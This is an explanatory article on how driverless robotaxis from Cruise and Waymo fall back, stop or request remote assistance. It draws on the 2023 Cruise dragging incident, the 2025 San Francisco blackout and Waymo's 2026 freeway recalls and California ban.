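Most of the public evidence about these responses in daily use comes from robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. It mainly concerns two American companies: Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that no longer runs robotaxis, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and offered freeway rides in five of them until November 2026.

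### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi has to reach this condition without a driver's help, both when a part fails and when the car leaves its operational design domain. The standard allows the car to stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or drive back to its depot. It doesn't specify which option designers should choose, and the best choice depends on the information the car has about its surroundings.

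A robotaxi can try the other responses before it stops. If roadworks block its street, for example, it might first slow down, which is a degraded mode. If it is still unsure, it abstains and asks for *remote assistance*. J3016 defines this as a person elsewhere giving the car information or advice, such as a new path around the roadworks, while the car still steers and brakes itself. (If the person steers from a distance, the standard calls it remote driving.) If no useful answer comes, the car pulls over or stops where it is. A bystander cannot tell whether that stop is a fallback or an abstention, because in both cases the car stands still with its hazard lights on.

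### Cruise: moving off from a safe stop

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

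The car had detected a collision and carried out a planned response. Cruise told federal regulators in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. After a side collision, leaving the lane reduces the risk of a second crash. The car had already stopped, and with a person underneath it should have stayed still, but it started moving again.

Pulling over was a backup manoeuvre that is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The car checked this with the same perception system that had just misjudged the crash. Remote staff could hardly have helped, because the car dragged the woman for only about four seconds, assuming it sped up and slowed down evenly. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, attributed the second stop to an abnormal wheel reading, so the car apparently never detected that it was dragging someone.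 Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after a collision like this one.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut

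On December 20, 2025, a substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without power (Fortune, 2025). That was nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across main roads, and many Waymo cars stopped.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes also sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car has made the safest choice. Waymo had added these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

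Fortune describes cars that switched on their hazard lights and stopped before an intersection, and others that stopped in the middle of one, forcing drivers to swerve around them. The outage was unfamiliar in its scale. The cars detected the dark traffic lights and abstained as planned, but the answers to their requests came too slowly. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to the congestion, though it blames the gridlock mainly on the power cut. It does not say how many requests the cars made, how many cars stalled or how long they waited.

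A small model with invented numbers can show how a fleet seizes up. Suppose that a company has 1,000 cars on the road and enough staff to answer 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks one question an hour, or about 17 a minute for the whole fleet, and the staff keep up easily. In a power cut, each moving car asks a question every 10 minutes, which makes 100 a minute. Cars begin to queue for answers. A waiting car asks nothing more, so the queue grows until the cars that are still moving ask only as many questions as the staff can answer. If $n$ cars are waiting,

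$$\frac{1000 - n}{10} = 40, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 600.$$

At that point 600 cars are stopped in the street, and each waits $600/40 = 15$ minutes. With twice the staff, 200 cars would be waiting, for 2.5 minutes each. If each car sent a question only every 30 minutes, the original staff could keep up without a lasting queue.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to staff. It gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This costs less than keeping enough staff on duty for a rare disaster, but a car that misjudges a dark intersection may now cross it without anyone having checked.

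Events like this one barely show up in per-vehicle rates. In the example, a four-hour power cut makes each car wait for 2.4 hours on average, which is about 0.05% of its time if it operates for 5,000 hours a year. If those waits were spread evenly over the year, an average of half a car would be stalled in the whole city, and almost nobody would notice. But when several cars stop in a row, they can close a street, whereas other drivers can get around a single stopped car. An operator therefore also needs to know the largest number of cars that stopped in one area at the same time. This number can be high because the cars share their software and maps, so one cause can lead all of them to the same decision.

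Elon Musk wrote that the power cut had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, according to Fortune (2025). But Tesla's cars in San Francisco still had a person behind the wheel, who could immediately decide what to do if the car was unsure.

The jam required a response from the whole fleet, so Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road immediately. "We need them to be more proactive," Lurie said afterwards, as reported in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The following Thursday, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after forecasters warned of a storm that might bring flash floods and more power cuts, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot. Pausing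 in advance avoids a queue of requests for remote help, because parked cars don't send any.

### Stops that block emergency crews

A robotaxi that stops to protect its passengers can delay an ambulance and harm the person waiting for it. Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), companies there will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely.

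California's new rules require driverless car companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also draw a zone on an electronic map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The California DMV, which publishes its own summary of the rules, can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. The rules set new standards for remote staff as well.

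These limits matter most when remote assistance is overloaded. A car waiting in a 15-minute queue for an answer may receive an instruction to leave but be unable to follow it. Operators therefore have to plan for the longest wait rather than the average.

### Cars that drove on

The cars were too cautious in the power cut, but several recalls in 2026 concern cars that kept going when they should have slowed down or stopped. American companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update can fix them.

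On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through and drove on at a reduced speed. This response was too weak. Slowing down helps when the danger is a long stopping distance, but even a slow car can lose control in deep water. Waymo had no final fix when it filed the report in May. As a temporary measure, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

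On freeways, the cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the June recall of 3,871 cars. The other rows come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Potter.

| Events in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo had already changed |
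|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, Phoenix | drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks, 6 times | no earlier change reported |
| May 18, San Francisco Bay Area | seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | better awareness of freeway closures and response to them |
| October 1 to November 6 | entered closed lanes, 8 times | June software to recognize construction zones |
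| Early November, Interstate 280 | one car tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic | June software to respond better to emergency vehicles in construction zones |
| November 9 | three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | November 6 update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |

The police on Interstate 280 were carrying out a *traffic break*. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them and clear the road ahead for a repair or rescue. Hogan found it confusing the first time but stayed behind the police car. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. No planned response by the car seems to have stopped it.

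Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind either recall, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* for the first and Rivers for the second. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if each entry had an independent 12% chance of a collision, 24 entries would all avoid one about 1 time in 20. Passengers were also frightened; one expected to die, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

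NHTSA's report attributes the May events to the cars wrongly prioritizing other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These faults need different remedies. Failing to recognize a closed lane is a detection failure. If a car recognizes the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard, its safety objective is badly chosen, as in the earlier example of the car that drives onto the verge because its lane looks slightly worse.

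The June software therefore changed both recognition and priorities. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and Waymo arranged for remote staff to do more once a car had entered one. Slowing down as a precaution is sensible at freeway speed. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 84 metres to stop. If it detects the cones from 100 metres away, it must start braking within about half a second. At 40 miles per hour, it has nearly 4 seconds. But a car that doesn't detect a possible construction zone won't slow down, and the entries in October and November suggest that this still happened, or that the cars again prioritized something else.

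On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV cited the traffic break and an incident in which three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, from November 17, puts it in the previous week, which would match the three cars on November 9. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had come after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 incidents.

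Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in the other states. On November 19 it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It has no software fix yet, so the remedy for now is to stay off freeways, much as the flood remedy was to avoid roads that might flood. This is a kind of abstention applied in advance to a whole class of roads. It works even when the car fails to detect anything unusual, but it also rules out freeway trips that would have gone well.

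### Stops that ended too early

Waymo's school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns cars that had correctly stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. In the report, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, and these may have contributed to the cars driving on too soon.

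According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

The second recall of November 19 covers Waymo cars that fail to stay stopped for police hand signals at junctions. It came after a collision involving a Waymo car that had been following an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

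These are failures of the rule for returning to normal operation. If a car treats "no officer in view" as "no officer", a lorry that blocks its view can cancel the instruction to stop. A latch would prevent that by keeping the car stopped until it detected a signal to go, such as a wave from the officer or the bus switching off its lights. But if the officer walks away without signalling, a latched car stays stopped until remote staff release it. Latches would therefore reduce early departures but increase requests to remote staff, and too many simultaneous requests have already caused problems in San Francisco.

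### What outsiders cannot tell

The public can see what a car did, but usually can't tell whether a fixed rule, a learned planner or a remote assistant chose the action. None of these recall reports identifies the component that raised an alarm, if any did, or gives an anomaly score. They also don't give the time between the first visible sign of the hazard and the car's response, so nobody outside the company can judge whether an alarm came before the last safe moment. The flood report is unusual because it at least establishes that the car had detected the danger.

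The number of successes is also missing. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between October 1 and November 9. If they encountered 1,000 closed lanes in that time, they handled 98.9% correctly, which would be alarming. If they encountered 100,000, they handled 99.99% correctly, which might compare well with the rate for human drivers.

Most of this information also comes from the companies. In its first written report to NHTSA about the 2023 collision, Cruise left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later admitted to filing a false report. Regulators' recording requirements help only if someone checks the companies' reports against the underlying data.

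### Waymo's safety record and its critics

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. According to Potter, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven cars, over the miles its cars have driven with no one at the wheel. By the end of 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously. Waymo calls the freeway events largely isolated, and Wilkins quotes a spokesperson who described the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

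A company can also change how its whole fleet drives faster than human drivers can change their habits. Waymo began installing its construction-zone software on June 16 and had updated all 3,871 affected cars by June 29.

Some passengers think this record justifies the stops. One who could not get a ride during the San Francisco power cut told Fortune that he thought it was "better safe than sorry". His argument is strong for a single car that really is unsure, since avoiding even a slight risk of injury is worth a minute's delay. The flood case also supports it, because a full stop would have been better than driving on slowly. The argument is weaker for a whole fleet, because the delays add up and affect people who never chose to ride in a robotaxi. No statistics record the crashes that cautious stops prevent, so nobody can use public data to weigh them against the blocked streets.

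The crash record does not fully answer the critics. Crash statistics leave out cases where a car enters a construction zone or blocks a fire engine without a collision. An average over all miles can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Suppose 5% of the miles are on freeways, and human drivers have the same number of injury crashes per mile on every road. If Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets but only 25% fewer on freeways, the average would still be 82% fewer.

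Hogan's objection is deeper. He thinks the cars handle normal conditions very well, but driving is also social. People wave each other through, read faces and improvise when the lights fail or a tree blocks the road, and no list of rules covers all of this. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) similarly describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for. Hogan still expects Waymo to succeed eventually, "recall by recall".

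The events of 2026 are a reason to doubt that this approach is enough on its own. Waymo corrected its response to ramp closures in April, but in May its cars drove between cones. It corrected that in June, but in October its cars entered closed lanes again. The update of November 6 lasted three days. Each correction may have worked for the cases it was designed for; the public record doesn't show how many entries it prevented. But a more general response, such as slowing down early whenever the road does not match the map, might have covered several of these cases, though with more false alarms.

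The DMV wants more than the overall crash record before it lets Waymo back onto California's freeways. It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date for a decision.
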